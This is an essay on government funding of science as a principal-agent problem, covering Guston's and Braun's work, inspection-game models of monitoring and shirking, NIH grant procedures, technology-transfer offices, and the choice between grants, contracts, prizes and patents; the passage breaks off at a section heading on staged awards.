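# Government sponsorship of science as a principal-agent problem

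## Why governments fund research they cannot judge

Governments pay for a great deal of scientific research, but the politicians and officials who supply the money can seldom do the research themselves or tell whether others have done it well. Political scientists and economists study this arrangement as a form of delegation. In *Principal-agent theory and the structure of science policy* (1996), David Guston, a political scientist who helped bring that approach to science policy, asked how nonscientists get scientists to do what citizens have decided. In *Between Politics and Science* (2000), he argued that this question comes before the question of how much to spend, the subject of most argument about science policy, because any answer about how much to spend already assumes some answer about how to get the work done.

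In 1884 Congress set up a joint committee, the Allison Commission, to examine four federal bureaus that surveyed land and coasts and reported the weather. Their combined budget was about $3 million a year. John Wesley Powell, the geologist who ran one of them, the Geological Survey, told the commission that researchers must constantly modify how their institutions work, so it was "impossible to directly restrict or control" such operations by law. Powell offered this as a reason to leave scientists alone. Guston accepts the premise that scientists know things about the conduct of research that politicians do not, but he does not find it reassuring, because a patron who cannot follow the work has good reason to worry about it.

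### The vocabulary of delegation

Guston uses principal-agent theory, which political scientists took from the economics of contracts. A principal wants a task done but cannot do it directly, so it delegates the task to an agent. When the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main United States funder of medical research, gives a university a grant to study kidney disease, NIH is the principal, and the university and the scientist who leads the project are its agents. Both sides gain from the exchange, but it is risky for the principal because the agent knows more about the work and may want something different from it.

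Two of the theory's terms, adverse selection and moral hazard, come from insurance. Adverse selection occurs when the principal chooses the wrong agent or project because it cannot see quality before the award. The people most eager to buy health insurance are often those most likely to fall ill, and they know their own health better than the insurer does. Similarly, when two laboratories propose the same kidney study, an official reading the applications may pick the better-written one over the one whose technique works. Moral hazard arises after the award. Just as fire insurance gives an owner a reason to burn the building down, a grant gives a scientist money to spend where the funder cannot watch, perhaps on a question she finds more interesting than the one she proposed.

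Shirking is any use of that opportunity to depart from the delegated task, from low effort to fraud. One of Guston's examples is "bootstrapping", the old laboratory practice of holding back money from one project to fund another, usually a more exploratory one. A scientist who bootstraps may be working nights and may be right about where the discovery lies, but she is still shirking in the technical sense because the principal paid for something else.

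Braun and Guston (2003) point out in *Principal–agent theory and research policy* that principals can shirk too, by failing to deliver the resources they promised. In *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*, a briefing for Congress, the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed reported grant terminations and frozen funds among possible disruptions to agencies' normal operations in 2026. Whether a particular termination breaks the agreement depends on the terms, but a laboratory that has hired people for five years and loses its money in the second has a complaint that fits this description of shirking.

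Neither the funder nor the scientist can easily settle on a fixed policy. Braun and Guston describe a model that van der Meulen published in 1998, in which the funder chooses to trust or to monitor and the scientist chooses whether to comply. If the scientist complies, monitoring wastes money, so the funder does better to trust. Once the funder trusts, the scientist gains by drifting towards her own interests. The funder then gains by monitoring, under which the scientist does better to comply, and the cycle repeats. No pair of fixed choices is a Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair that neither party would want to change alone. In van der Meulen's solution, a funder and a scientific community that expect to deal with each other for decades can sustain cooperation that a single exchange would not support.

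### From the voter to the laboratory

Guston traces a grant through several delegations, from voters to their representatives, from representatives to executive agencies, and from agencies to grantees. When the grantee is a university, it delegates again, to the investigator who does the research.

| Principal | Agent | What the principal can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | Legislators | Speeches, votes, budget totals | Which research the budget will buy |
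| Legislature | Funding agency | Budget requests, testimony, reports | What the research ought to cost, and whether the agency chose well |
| Funding agency | University | Applications, accounts, progress reports, papers | What happens in the laboratory between reports |
| University | Investigator | Payroll, purchases, complaints | Whether the data support the paper, if nobody else on campus works on the question |

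Even the first link is unclear in the United States, because voters have no central research budget to look up. Congress typically spreads the money over nine of its twelve regular appropriations bills, according to an earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service's briefing (2025).

Scholars have written most about the link between legislature and agency. The economist William Niskanen argued in 1971 that a legislative committee and a government bureau form a "bilateral monopoly", with one buyer and one seller. The bureau can learn what the legislators want from their speeches and bills. The committee has no market price to compare with the bureau's request, so the bureau ends up with a larger budget than well-informed legislators would have granted. A rival school holds that Congress has all the leverage it needs through budgets, new laws, confirmations and hearings. Guston thinks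 this division into schools is too simple and treats the relationship as running in both directions. For research, the two positions are compatible, because Congress can punish an agency severely without knowing whether the agency deserved it.

In Guston's account, researchers are also agents of the legislature, because the agency that pays them is the legislature's agent. A member of Congress may therefore ask what a particular scientist did with a grant, even though everything the member knows about it has come through an agency and a university.

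### Why research is harder to delegate than most services

People routinely buy from sellers who know much more than they do. Guston gives the example of his greengrocer, who understands growing seasons and quality far better than he does. But a customer can judge the vegetables by eating them that evening, and can go to another shop the next day if they are bad.

A research funder has only weak ways to check the work it pays for. When an experiment finds nothing, an outsider may be unable to tell whether the idea was wrong or the work was careless. The value of a successful project may appear long after the grant has ended, and it often goes to someone other than the funder. Guston notes that research reaches the public through intermediaries such as educated students and outside markets. The funder also has no market price to go by, because government is close to being the only buyer of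 this research and universities are close to being the only sellers. It therefore has to rely on specialists, who belong to the same profession as the researchers they judge and sometimes disagree with one another.

*Not a Hundred Millionaires* (Kevles 2013) recounts a case from Powell's own career. In the late 1870s Powell warned that the land beyond the 100th meridian, about 40 per cent of the continental United States, had too little rain for the 160-acre farms on which public land policy depended. Other earth scientists, some veterans of the western surveys, believed that cultivation and tree planting would bring rain, and rainfall happened to increase during that decade. The National Academy of Sciences, which Congress had created to advise the government, backed Powell, but western congressmen sided with their settlers, and Congress kept the 160-acre system. In the 1880s the rains stopped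 and many farmers failed. Congress had received sound advice, but rival experts disagreed with it, the recent weather seemed to support them, and many western members had constituents who badly wanted Powell to be wrong.

Guston leaves open whether science is a unique case of delegation. He argues that its peculiarities, if it has any, only widen the gap in knowledge that every principal faces. This is fair as theory, but the size of the gap matters a good deal to a funder choosing remedies, because a funder that will not see the outcome for twenty years cannot simply pay by results.

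### What patrons rely on instead

In *Forms of Patronage* (1990), as Guston summarises it, the theorist Stephen Turner argues that politicians who fund science hold the discretionary power while scientists hold the knowledge, so the politicians look for substitutes for what they cannot understand. These include trust, personal relations and public attestations, which are standards that researchers openly profess and can show that they follow. Politicians also rely on what Turner calls metonyms, parts that stand for the whole, of which financial accountability is the chief example. Clean accounts show only that a laboratory is careful about something an auditor can check, and the patron infers from this that the science is good.

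Patrons made such inferences long before Congress existed. *From Keeping 'Nature's Secrets' to the Institutionalization of 'Open Science'* (David, 2001) traces key elements of today's publicly funded open science partly to asymmetric information and reputation under early modern patronage. On this account, patrons who could not judge the work themselves already relied partly on reputation.

The Allison Commission behaved much as Turner would predict. Its six members asked about subsistence payments at the Coast Survey and the quality of the coffee at Fort Myer, where the army trained its weather observers. Treasury auditors, Kevles writes, were reportedly looking into claims that Powell overpaid favourites, printed lavish books on irrelevant subjects and gave government fossils to a paleontologist at Yale. Guston (1994), in *Congressmen and scientists in the making of science policy*, takes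 these inquiries seriously. Powell was right that a statute cannot steer an investigation, but pay, printing and food were "small but manageable parts of the larger enterprise", and Congress could govern them through itemised appropriations and control over promotions.

Judging science by its financial accounts can mislead in either direction. A scientist who invents data can still keep accurate receipts. Powell's survey drew many complaints about money, but Kevles judged its work to be world-class.

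### The postwar bargain and its decline

After the Second World War American policy moved closer to what Powell had asked for. Scholars call the arrangement the "social contract for science": the government would pay, scientists would govern themselves, and benefits would follow. The phrase is younger than the policy. In *Retiring the Social Contract for Science*, an essay for Issues in Science and Technology (2000), Guston points out that Vannevar Bush's 1945 report *Science, The Endless Frontier*, which most observers treat as the source, never mentions such a contract. Neither does John Steelman's *Science and Public Policy*, which followed it. What Guston finds in both is a set of common assumptions:

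- the federal government and the universities would be partners in basic research;
- scientists were honest recipients of public money;
- results would turn easily into economic and other benefits;
- politics and science should stay apart.

Instead of inspecting research, the government relied on two beliefs. The first was that scientists' self-regulation would guarantee integrity. The second was that research would be productive because, according to the "linear model", basic research leads to applied research, then to products and finally to social benefit. A government that paid for basic research could therefore count on the social benefit. Steelman relied on the "intelligence, initiative, and integrity of the scientific worker", whereas an insurer in the same position hires doctors and fire investigators to check claims. In van der Meulen's terms, the government had chosen to trust scientists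 and continued to do so.

Politicians challenged the bargain several times. They questioned the loyalty of NIH-funded scientists in the early 1950s, NIH's accountability around 1960, the usefulness of basic research in the late 1960s and the safety of genetic research in the 1970s. According to Guston, none of these disputes overturned the assumption that scientific integrity and productivity were automatic.

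Congress stopped accepting either part of that assumption in the late 1970s and early 1980s. When House and Senate committees began to examine cases of scientific misconduct, Philip Handler, president of the National Academy of Sciences, assured them that the community dealt with the problem in "an effective, democratic, and self-correcting mode". Congress soon came to doubt this and passed legislation directing institutions to adopt procedures for handling allegations; NIH later opened an office to oversee them. Members of Congress, worried about a weak economy, also concluded that discoveries were not reaching industry on their own. Three laws, the Stevenson-Wydler and Bayh-Dole acts of 1980 and the Federal Technology Transfer Act of 1986, made it easier to bring discoveries to market, chiefly by shifting intellectual property rights from the government to the institutions and researchers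 it sponsored. Guston concludes that monitoring and incentives had replaced trust, managed by what he calls boundary organizations, which answer to both politics and science.

The dates fit misconduct and patents well, but the account is less secure as a general history of trust. Congress was already examining the bureaus' spending in Powell's day, and Guston says that the postwar bargain included no agreed method for choosing projects, since there was no prominent consensus behind peer review at the time. In *Science on Demand*, Turner argues that the image of the scientist as an independent truth-seeker served to justify public funding of basic research, and that the funding system effectively eliminated this independence. If he is right, the need to win the next grant disciplined scientists whether or not anyone inspected their work.

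### The money, and the life of one grant

The sums are now far larger than those the Allison Commission examined. Using data from the White House budget office, the Congressional Research Service puts federal spending authority for research and development at $202.3 billion in fiscal year 2024 and an estimated $192.2 billion in 2025. These totals cover weapons development, buildings and equipment as well as science. For 2026 the president requested $181.4 billion, of which the Department of Defense would have received 62 per cent. NIH's research funding would have fallen by 41 per cent to $27.0 billion. Congress instead gave NIH $19.6 billion more than the president requested, a rise of 1 per cent on the year before. It cut the National Science Foundation, which funds research across most other fields, by 3 per cent, although the president had proposed cutting the foundation's research money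 by more than half.

The president's 2027 budget again proposed deep cuts. *Innovation Lightbulb*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that some congressional appropriators pushed back while others explored moderate reductions. The agencies thus serve two principals, the president and Congress, who disagree. Braun and Guston observe that having several principals tends to favour the agent. In 2026 it did protect NIH's budget, though a scientist planning a five-year study might have preferred a single principal with stable plans.

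Later sections mostly examine events in the life of a single award. The standard NIH grant for one research project, the R01, runs for up to five years. The first four steps below guard mainly against adverse selection, and the others mainly against moral hazard. NIH does not routinely repeat experiments at any step.

1. The investigator writes an application that sets out aims, methods, staff and budget. The university submits it, because the university will be legally responsible for the money.
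2. NIH assigns the application to one of its institutes, which may fund it, and to a study section, a panel made up mostly of outside scientists, which assesses its merit.
3. The institute's advisory council, whose members include people from outside science, carries out a second review.
4. The institute decides whether to pay, weighing the reviews against its budget and priorities. It first asks for outstanding documents, such as ethics approvals and a list of the investigator's other funding.
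5. NIH sends the university a notice of award stating the amount and the conditions. The university opens an account, and the investigator hires staff and buys equipment against it.
6. Each year the investigator reports on results, publications and changes of plan, and the university accounts for the spending. A program officer, the NIH scientist responsible for the grant, reads the progress report. Where NIH pays year by year, the next instalment depends on it.
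7. When the grant ends, the university has 120 days to submit a final progress report, a final financial report and a statement of any inventions. An investigator who wants to continue the work applies for a renewal and competes again.

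## Delegating through funding agencies and boundary organizations

A legislature that wants research done must decide who will hand out the money. Congress sometimes names the recipient itself through an earmark, and it also pays scientists in the government's own laboratories. For university research, governments commonly set up an intermediary, such as NIH or a European research council, and let it choose the recipients.

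Braun and Guston explain why governments delegate through funding agencies. Ordinary ministries lacked direct contact with scientists, but a funding agency is close to the field and can learn what scientists know. Politicians also avoid having to work out research policy in detail. One agency that depends directly on government and has a formal duty to serve it is easier to influence than thousands of scientists scattered across universities. However, using an agency adds another delegation, and the agency may shirk its own duties to the government while it polices the scientists.

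### Three parties and the risk of capture

Principal-agent models usually describe two parties. Braun (1993), in *Who Governs Intermediary Agencies?*, added scientists as a third party in his comparison of agencies that promote and conduct research in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. Agencies need scientists to write proposals, review them and help plan programmes. Braun found that the agencies had formed cooperative and "almost symbiotic" relationships with the researchers they paid.

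He called this a double-edged sword for politicians. Researchers more readily accept a political programme from an agency they know and have a say in, but compromise and coalition-building inside the agency then shape the programme. Suppose a health minister wants more research on falls among old people. The agency consults geriatricians, bone specialists and neuroscientists, who each argue that the subject needs more work in their own field. The final call for proposals is broad enough to include all of them, so the minister gets willing applicants but less research on falls than intended.

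The government delegates to a funding agency, which in turn delegates to scientists. Braun and Guston explain that Braun thought it too simple to treat these as two ordinary delegations, because each relationship changes the other. If the agency leans towards the scientists, the government looks for ways to tighten its control. Scientists, in turn, change how they cooperate with the agency when the government forces it to follow political priorities. The agency does best when it is independent enough of both the government and the scientists to balance them.

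When the balance fails, either scientists or politicians capture the agency. Braun and Arie Rip, another scholar of research councils, thought scientists had captured many councils after the Second World War. By 2003 Braun and Guston saw politicians capturing them instead, and expected neither kind of capture to last. The risk also differs between countries. Guston notes that European research councils are semi-public while NIH is wholly a government body, so he thinks Braun's account fits Europe better than the United States.

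A government can lose control of its research priorities without anyone openly defying it, as happened in the Netherlands. *The Use of S&T Indicators in Science Policy* (van der Meulen, 1997) reports that in 1991 the Dutch government compared six countries and concluded that it should give more to the natural, engineering and life sciences. Its 1993 science budget named eight areas for the universities to strengthen. Some universities made plans, others showed that they had already strengthened the areas, and committees from the disciplines coordinated the work. The government could check only in the most general terms whether its priorities had been met. A department that can decide which of its existing projects count towards a priority has little reason to start new ones.

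William Niskanen proposed creating rivals to a bureau that knew more than the legislators overseeing it. As Guston recounts, legislators could then compare costs, and an agency that lagged behind would risk its budget. Rival agencies would do less to prevent capture, however, if they all drew their reviewers from the same profession.

Politicians may also leave their existing powers unused. *The third force?*, a study of independent regulators in four European nations between 1990 and 2001, found that elected politicians did not appoint party politicians to them, force members out early, reverse their decisions or cut their budgets and powers. It suggests that politicians may have controlled the regulators by other means, or may have valued the regulators' independence more than the control they gave up. The same question arises when a legislature never punishes its research council, although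 the study covered only regulators.

### What can steady the relationship

In *Science policies as principal-agent games* (1998), van der Meulen looked for arrangements that could steady the cycle of trust and monitoring in his game. Braun and Guston list four:

- A funding agency can balance the interests of government and scientists.
- Peer review suits both sides. The government gets a judgment it cannot make, and scientists keep that judgment within the profession.
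- Agreement on policy goals leaves scientists with less to gain by departing from the task.
- Competition that the funder organises gives each scientist a reason to comply, since a rival could take the next grant.

Monitoring still remains incomplete. Van der Meulen (1997) observes that a principal has the right to monitor but little ability to do so, because checks cost money and agents' reports on themselves are unreliable unless something rewards honesty. Scientists have their own reasons to evaluate one another, since they use one another's results. The funder must still trust them to some extent, and they must also trust the funder, because scientists are more likely to keep performing well if they can count on continued funding or some autonomy in return.

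From about 1992, the association of Dutch universities had an international committee evaluate the research in each discipline every five years, under a strict protocol. Van der Meulen treats such a committee as a temporary agent of both the government and the discipline. The government learns how good the research is, and the discipline answers to fellow specialists.

### An inspection game with numbers

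The illustrative game below uses invented numbers and is separate from van der Meulen's model. A funder can trust a researcher or monitor her, and she can comply or shirk. The funder loses 1 by monitoring, which detects shirking half the time. It loses 50 if shirking goes undetected, but detected shirking causes it no further loss. The researcher gains 1 by shirking and loses 20 if caught. Each cell lists the funder's average payoff, then the researcher's.

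| | Researcher complies | Researcher shirks |
|---|---|---|
| Funder trusts | 0, 0 | −50, 1 |
| Funder monitors | −1, 0 | −26, −9 |

In every cell, at least one side would do better by switching, so no fixed pair of choices is stable. The only equilibrium is in mixed strategies, where each side chooses its options with set probabilities. Each side's probabilities must leave the other indifferent between its options, since a side that strictly preferred one option would always take it.

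If the funder monitors a share *m* of the time, a researcher can expect 1 − (½ × 20 × *m*), or 1 − 10*m*, from shirking and 0 from complying. The two are equal when *m* is 10 per cent. If researchers shirk a share *s* of the time, the funder loses 50*s* on average by trusting them and 1 + 25*s* by monitoring them. These are equal when *s* is 4 per cent.

In a portfolio of 1,000 grants, the funder monitors 100, and about 40 researchers shirk. The funder monitors four of those 40 and catches two.

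If the penalty doubles to 40, a researcher who shirks can expect 1 − 20*m*, so monitoring 5 per cent of grants is enough to leave her indifferent. The penalty does not enter the funder's calculation, so shirking stays at 4 per cent. The funder saves no money either, because it spends 50 less on checks across the 1,000 grants but catches one shirker instead of two, and the extra undetected case costs it 50.

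Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, proved the general result using the example of speeding drivers and the police. A driver deciding whether to speed may treat the chance of meeting a patrol like the chance of rain. Tsebelis called this the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who behaved as if he were alone until he found a footprint. Unlike rain, the police respond to drivers, and they send out fewer patrols when they find less speeding. Rewarding good behaviour has the same effect as punishing bad behaviour, because it too changes only the driver's payoffs. Tsebelis applied the argument to hierarchies, where he expected superiors to raise rewards and penalties so that they could monitor less.

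To reduce shirking, a funder has to change its own payoffs. If each check in the illustration caught every shirker it examined, shirking would fall to 2 per cent and monitoring to 5 per cent. Peer review helps if it makes checks cheaper or better at catching shirkers. Competition for the next grant works more like a larger penalty, and shared goals reduce the gain from shirking. In this single exchange, both would reduce monitoring but not shirking, unless the gain disappeared entirely. They may do more over a long relationship, as van der Meulen argued.

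The result assumes, among other things, that the penalty is large enough to deter a researcher who expects to be checked. In the illustration, a researcher facing a penalty below 2 would shirk even if the funder monitored every grant, so raising the penalty from 1 to 20 would cut shirking from 100 per cent to 4 per cent.

The funder also cannot commit in advance to a rate of monitoring. If it publicly committed to monitoring 11 per cent of grants, every researcher would do better to comply, and its total cost over 1,000 grants would fall from 2,000 to 110. A larger penalty would then save money, because less monitoring would be enough to make researchers comply. Tsebelis argued that police who choose a rate first would relax once drivers stopped speeding, but that follows only if nothing holds them to the announced rate. A funder could hold itself to a rate by giving the checks to a separate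 office with a fixed quota, which is one practical argument for an intermediary.

The two sides must also adjust to each other fully. Tsebelis showed that people who simply repeat whatever worked better last time reach the same equilibrium, so neither side needs to be a brilliant strategist. He also saw some support in Daniel Nagin's 1978 review for the National Academy of Sciences, which found the evidence for deterrence inconclusive. But the evidence could also be inconclusive if penalties had a modest effect that the studies could not isolate.

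In a laboratory experiment at the University of Leipzig, described in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, Rauhut and Junker (2009) let participants steal money from one another while other participants decided whether to pay for an inspection. With 196 people making 30 decisions each, they compared a fine of 6 points with one of 25. In theory, the higher fine should have left theft at 50 per cent and cut inspections from 83 to 20 per cent. Instead, theft fell, and inspections fell by less than predicted. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters because people reason imperfectly about their opponents. For a funder, this suggests that heavier penalties can reduce shirking somewhat, provided that monitors cut inspections by less than the theory predicts.

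*Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* models a further difficulty with monitoring by an intermediary. The authority sees how many offenders its monitor detects, but not how hard the monitor looked or how many people offended. A low count may mean that close monitoring deterred nearly everyone or that the monitor barely looked. Where several levels of effort would produce the same count, the authority can induce only the lowest. Raising the expected punishment can then weaken deterrence, because it lowers the maximum effort the authority can induce. The problem reverses when the monitor cares strongly about stopping offences, which is a reason to examine an agency's staff as well as its rules.

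### Technology transfer as a boundary organization

Guston proposes the boundary organization, which has principals in both politics and science, as a way to stabilize the relationship between the two. It is stable because it is accountable to opposing authorities, each of which supplies something it needs. He distinguishes it from bodies that protect themselves by keeping politicians at a distance.

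His main example for the productivity of research is the Office of Technology Transfer at NIH. Under the technology-transfer laws of the 1980s, the office helped NIH scientists secure rights in their inventions and find companies to license them. Its staff included scientists, lawyers, and experts in marketing and licensing. His corresponding example for the honesty of research is the Office of Research Integrity, which oversees misconduct cases.

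The political principals are the members of Congress and officials who want public research to help the economy. They receive patents, licences and royalty figures, which they can count without understanding the biology. The scientific principals are the researchers, who, as Guston writes in Issues in Science and Technology, used intellectual property to add to their laboratory resources, research connections and personal income. Paying inventors a share of the royalties also gives the agent a stake in the outcome the principal wants, in line with Niskanen's advice to let bureaucrats keep part of what they save.

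The patent makes this cooperation possible. Guston borrows the sociologist Joan Fujimura's term "standardized package" for something that people from different worlds can work on together while each uses it for their own purpose. A patent on a genetically altered bacterium may represent credit for being first after years of research to its inventor, and a possible drug and a reason to be more generous to that kind of research to a policymaker. Neither has to adopt the other's view, and the office handles disputes over what counts as a useful invention as part of its daily work, so they don't become a quarrel between Congress and the laboratories.

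Universities took up technology transfer widely. *Dockets Deals and Sagas* cites a 2000 survey of 142 American universities, in which all but ten had begun formal efforts, 53 of them during the 1990s. Some universities, though, may simply have wanted the royalties.

Guston's theory describes stable boundary organizations better than it predicts them, because he counts an organization as successful when it satisfies both sets of principals and takes that success as the sign of a stable boundary. Patents are also an incomplete measure of what the public gets from research, and Guston himself calls this notion of productivity too narrow. He points to the Health Effects Institute as a broader model. The federal government and the car industry collaborate on the institute's clean-air research, and each has reason to want results that the other will accept.

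### From blind delegation to networks

A government can also change the terms on which it delegates. *Lasting tensions in research policy-making* (Braun, 2003) describes policymakers' persistent difficulty in getting the greatest public benefit from research while leaving scientists independent. In the past, policymakers relied on blind delegation and incentives.

Under blind delegation, the government provides the money and lets scientists choose the work, much as in the postwar bargain. Shirking is hard to detect, and sometimes even to define, because the government has asked for little in particular. Incentives, such as extra money for work on a priority disease, draw scientists towards the government's goals. But a scientist may have to give up a promising line of work to pursue those goals, so she has a motive to describe her old project in the language of the new programme. Braun thinks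 that the period of level budgets, often called the "steady state", did produce more research directed at society's needs, but did not remove the tension between scientists' goals and the government's.

Two newer modes of delegation are meant to change how scientists weigh that cost. In delegation by contract, the state still relies on political guidance and ties the money to agreed work. In delegation to networks, the state acts as a "facilitator" that helps scientists organise cooperation with the users of research, such as firms or farmers. A scientist who plans a project with farmers from the start may come to see their problem as her own.

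Braun argues that both modes can make moral hazard less likely. Braun and Guston describe his findings differently in their introduction to the same journal issue, writing that market-oriented delegation increases moral hazard and that networks look like a promising way to overcome it. If "market-oriented" means contracts, the two accounts conflict. Contracts could plausibly increase moral hazard as well as reduce it, because a researcher who knows exactly which results the funder will count can deliver those and neglect the rest.

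Networks have proved harder to run than the theory suggests. Klerkx and Leeuwis (2008), in *Delegation of authority in research funding to networks*, studied Dutch agricultural research that users helped to plan and carry out. The arrangement created several tensions, and government, researchers, research councils and user groups all had to learn new roles. Klerkx and Leeuwis found principal-agent theory useful for analysing these relationships but thought it needed to be supplemented with theories of how several parties produce knowledge together.

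Van der Meulen reached a compatible result in Norway, where one research council housed all types of funding in separate divisions. Braun and Guston report that the divisions differed in how far they accepted strategic funding, partly because of their contacts with users. He treated users as a fourth party in the game. Two funders with identical rules may therefore behave differently because they deal with different users.

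### Do scientists behave like agents?

Researchers may not experience these relationships as the theory describes them. Morris, whose study Braun and Guston summarise, asked how scientists deal with policymakers as principals. She found that features of the research system, including the funding agencies, soften the demands on scientists. Scientists had more freedom, fewer conflicts with policymakers and lighter accountability duties than the model suggests, and they could work without feeling that they were merely agents. A defender of the theory could answer that a well-designed intermediary is supposed to produce this result, but the findings count against any version that assumes constant conflict.

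In *Principals, agents and contracts*, Caswill (2003) examined awards from nine public funders in six countries and one supranational funder. He concluded that all the awards, despite their variety, were contracts that delegated resources. According to Braun and Guston, he also found that funders rarely monitored these contracts and that scientists almost never shirked. Agency staff wanted researchers to have freedom, and researchers complied because they hoped for more funding later. This is van der Meulen's cooperative solution, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks, because a funder that rarely checks will seldom find shirking. The inspection game also predicts rare monitoring and rare shirking when the parties don't trust each other.

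Elizabeth Shove makes a more far-reaching objection in *Principals, agents, actors and research programmes* (2003), which examines programmes run by the United Kingdom, the European Union and the European Science Foundation. She grants that principal-agent theory can easily account for a researcher who moves between funders and uses their programmes for her own ends, because that is shirking. But she argues that the theory misses the cumulative effect of these dealings. Scientists who take part in many programmes build networks across them, and neither the funding agency nor the programme director can control how these networks develop. In time the programmes become actors in their own right. Someone who inspected each grant separately could find every researcher in compliance and still not see that the field had reorganised itself.

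Braun and Guston reply that principal-agent theory already covers many agents under one principal, and predicts that the principal benefits only if the agents compete. On this view, Shove's scientists turned the programmes to their own use because they cooperated. That explains why the funder lost control but not where the field went afterwards, which was the larger part of her complaint. *Governing science* makes a related point about the whole literature. Since most science policies aim to change the direction or quality of research, it argues, scholars need to trace how a policy affects the content of the science, which a study of contracts and committees may not do.

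Shirking by the principal, which Braun and Guston say most of the literature leaves out, also affects these calculations. For many researchers, the main penalty for shirking is losing future grants, which deters only those who expect the grants to arrive. A government that ends awards early or lets promised budgets lapse weakens this expectation, even among scientists who did nothing wrong. If the penalty in the illustration fell from 20 to 4, the funder would have to monitor half of its grants to keep researchers indifferent between working and shirking.

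## Choosing between grants, contracts, prizes and staged awards

A funding agency must decide whether to pay for an attempt, a finished result or a record of earlier work, and whether to release the money all at once or in stages.

### Matching the payment to the research

Azoulay and Li (2022), in *Scientific Grant Funding*, sort the main forms of payment by whether the funder can specify the result in advance and whether the producer can capture the result's value, usually by selling it.

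| | Producer can capture the value | Producer cannot or should not capture it |
|---|---|---|
| Funder can specify the result | Contract | Prize |
| Funder cannot specify the result | Patent | Grant |

Contracts suit a customer that knows what it wants. During the Second World War the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which coordinated American military research, used contracts to buy specific research products. In defence work a single large customer can set the objectives, pay for what it receives and penalise a contractor that fails to deliver.

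A funder offering a prize needs a clear test of success. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million for an improvement to the software that recommended films to its customers. It supplied the data and a single measure of accuracy, and more than 2,000 teams entered. Netflix didn't have to guess beforehand which team was best, so it largely avoided adverse selection. The teams, however, had to pay for their own work. Bjerke, Ottaviani and Oxley (2022), in *Funding Science in an Uncertain World*, suggest that the need for entrants to fund themselves may explain why funders use prizes so little.

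A patent lets the market set the reward. Novartis developed the leukaemia drug Gleevec without officials specifying the molecule, and its revenue from the drug peaked at $4.65 billion in 2015. But the company built on NIH-funded studies from the 1960s to the 1980s, which traced the disease to an overactive signalling molecule. No firm had much reason to pay for those studies, since nobody knew they would lead to a drug and competitors could have used the findings for free. Patents also allow high prices. The maker of Zolgensma, a gene therapy for a rare childhood disease, charged $2.1 million per patient.

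Grants suit research whose result nobody can describe beforehand and whose value spreads widely. The National Science Foundation supported the discovery of *Thermus aquaticus*, a bacterium from Yellowstone National Park whose enzymes work in extreme heat. Azoulay and Li remark that critics might easily have cited this research as wasteful spending. In the 1980s Kary Mullis and the Cetus Corporation used the organism to develop the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA that is now standard in forensics and paternity testing.

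An award's name can be a poor guide to its terms. The Office of Naval Research, founded in 1946, was legally allowed to award only contracts, but it put little emphasis on deliverables, and Azoulay and Li say its contracts functioned much like grants.

### Why grants invite moral hazard

A buyer can withhold payment if a contractor fails to deliver an engine. A funder that gives a grant for kidney research pays in advance, and the grant does not require the scientist to discover anything. The funder also cannot reclaim the money if the research fails, as a lender could, or take a share of the returns if it succeeds, as an investor could.

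Some recipients steal the money. Ridley, Sun and Xu (2025), in *Optimal Push, Pull, and Failure Funding for Global Health*, describe a malaria vaccine programme run by the United States Agency for International Development. Researchers diverted grant funds and were charged with theft and conspiracy, and the project director later pleaded guilty to taking kickbacks. Shirking, such as assigning weaker staff or failing to follow up patients, is much harder to prove.

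Funders pay in advance anyway because few scientists can equip a laboratory from their own savings. Spreading the money over many projects also makes individual failures easier to bear. Suppose each of 200,000 projects costs $1 million and has a one in 100,000 chance of leading to a cure for cancer. Almost every project will fail, but if their chances are independent, the $200 billion portfolio has about an 86 per cent chance of producing a cure. Azoulay and Li use this example, but they print the odds as one in 10 million, which would give the portfolio only about a 2 per cent chance.

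Funders also have reason to let scientists choose their own questions. *Designing Scientific Grants* (Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser, 2024) cites a model by Philippe Aghion and colleagues in which scientists accept lower salaries in return for this freedom. Early in a line of research, when its commercial value is least certain, the freedom is worth having even if some scientists drift away from the goal.

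Scientists who bootstrap use money from one grant to start the next project without asking permission. They have reason to, because NIH mostly funds what Azoulay and Li call "mature basic research", which already has preliminary evidence, and gathering that evidence takes money. A kidney researcher, for example, can spend part of her current grant on a side experiment and include the results in her next application.

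Diverting money from a current grant to a side experiment can help the funder, which then judges the next proposal on a result instead of a promise. But the approved study may run short of staff, and the side experiment will be charged to the wrong project. The practice also favours established scientists over newcomers, who have no earlier grant to divert. A funder could let grantees spend a fixed share of each grant on unplanned work, which would at least let them report the spending openly.

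### Rewarding past work

In 1610 Galileo discovered four moons of Jupiter, named them after the Medici family, and asked the Grand Duke of Tuscany for a post that would free him from teaching. He promised further inventions, but the duke could already judge him by his discovery. Carnehl and colleagues introduce their account of grants with this story, and use a model from Stephen Maurer and Suzanne Scotchmer (2004) to show how rewarding past work can discourage shirking.

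In the model, a researcher gains a private benefit *v*, such as career advancement, from each grant. Doing the work costs her *k*, which she can avoid by shirking. In each later period she has a chance *q* of finding another idea worth funding, and she discounts the future at rate *r*. The funder gives every newcomer one grant and afterwards funds only those who did the work on all their earlier grants.

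A researcher who shirks receives *v* now and nothing later. One who works receives *v* − *k* now and can expect (*q*/*r*)(*v* − *k*) from future grants. Working is therefore at least as good as shirking when

*q* ≥ *rk* / (*v* − *k*).

Suppose a funder drops any researcher who takes a grant and delivers nothing. If a grant is worth 10 to a researcher, the work costs her 6 and the discount rate is 20 per cent, she will work only if she expects a fundable idea in at least 30 per cent of periods. Less productive researchers will take one grant, deliver nothing and lose future funding. The rule therefore reduces moral hazard among productive researchers and gradually corrects adverse selection, but the funder wastes one grant on each researcher who shirks.

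If doubts about future budgets made the researcher discount at 40 per cent instead of 20, she would need a fundable idea in 60 per cent of periods. The threat of losing later grants also has little effect on someone who can turn to another funder or seldom needs a grant. And the model assumes that the funder finds out after each grant whether the researcher worked, but funders often cannot.

Governments can also fund institutions based on the research they have already produced. Bjerke and colleagues describe a 1985 proposal to fund departments by a formula based largely on their research output, and say that the United Kingdom's Research Excellence Framework essentially follows it. Finished work is easier to judge than a speculative proposal, but a new department has little of it. Some governments also fund their own research institutes, where directors divide the budget. Azoulay and Li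 knew of no empirical evidence on whether such institutes do better or worse than grants that outside scientists compete for.

### Releasing the money in stages

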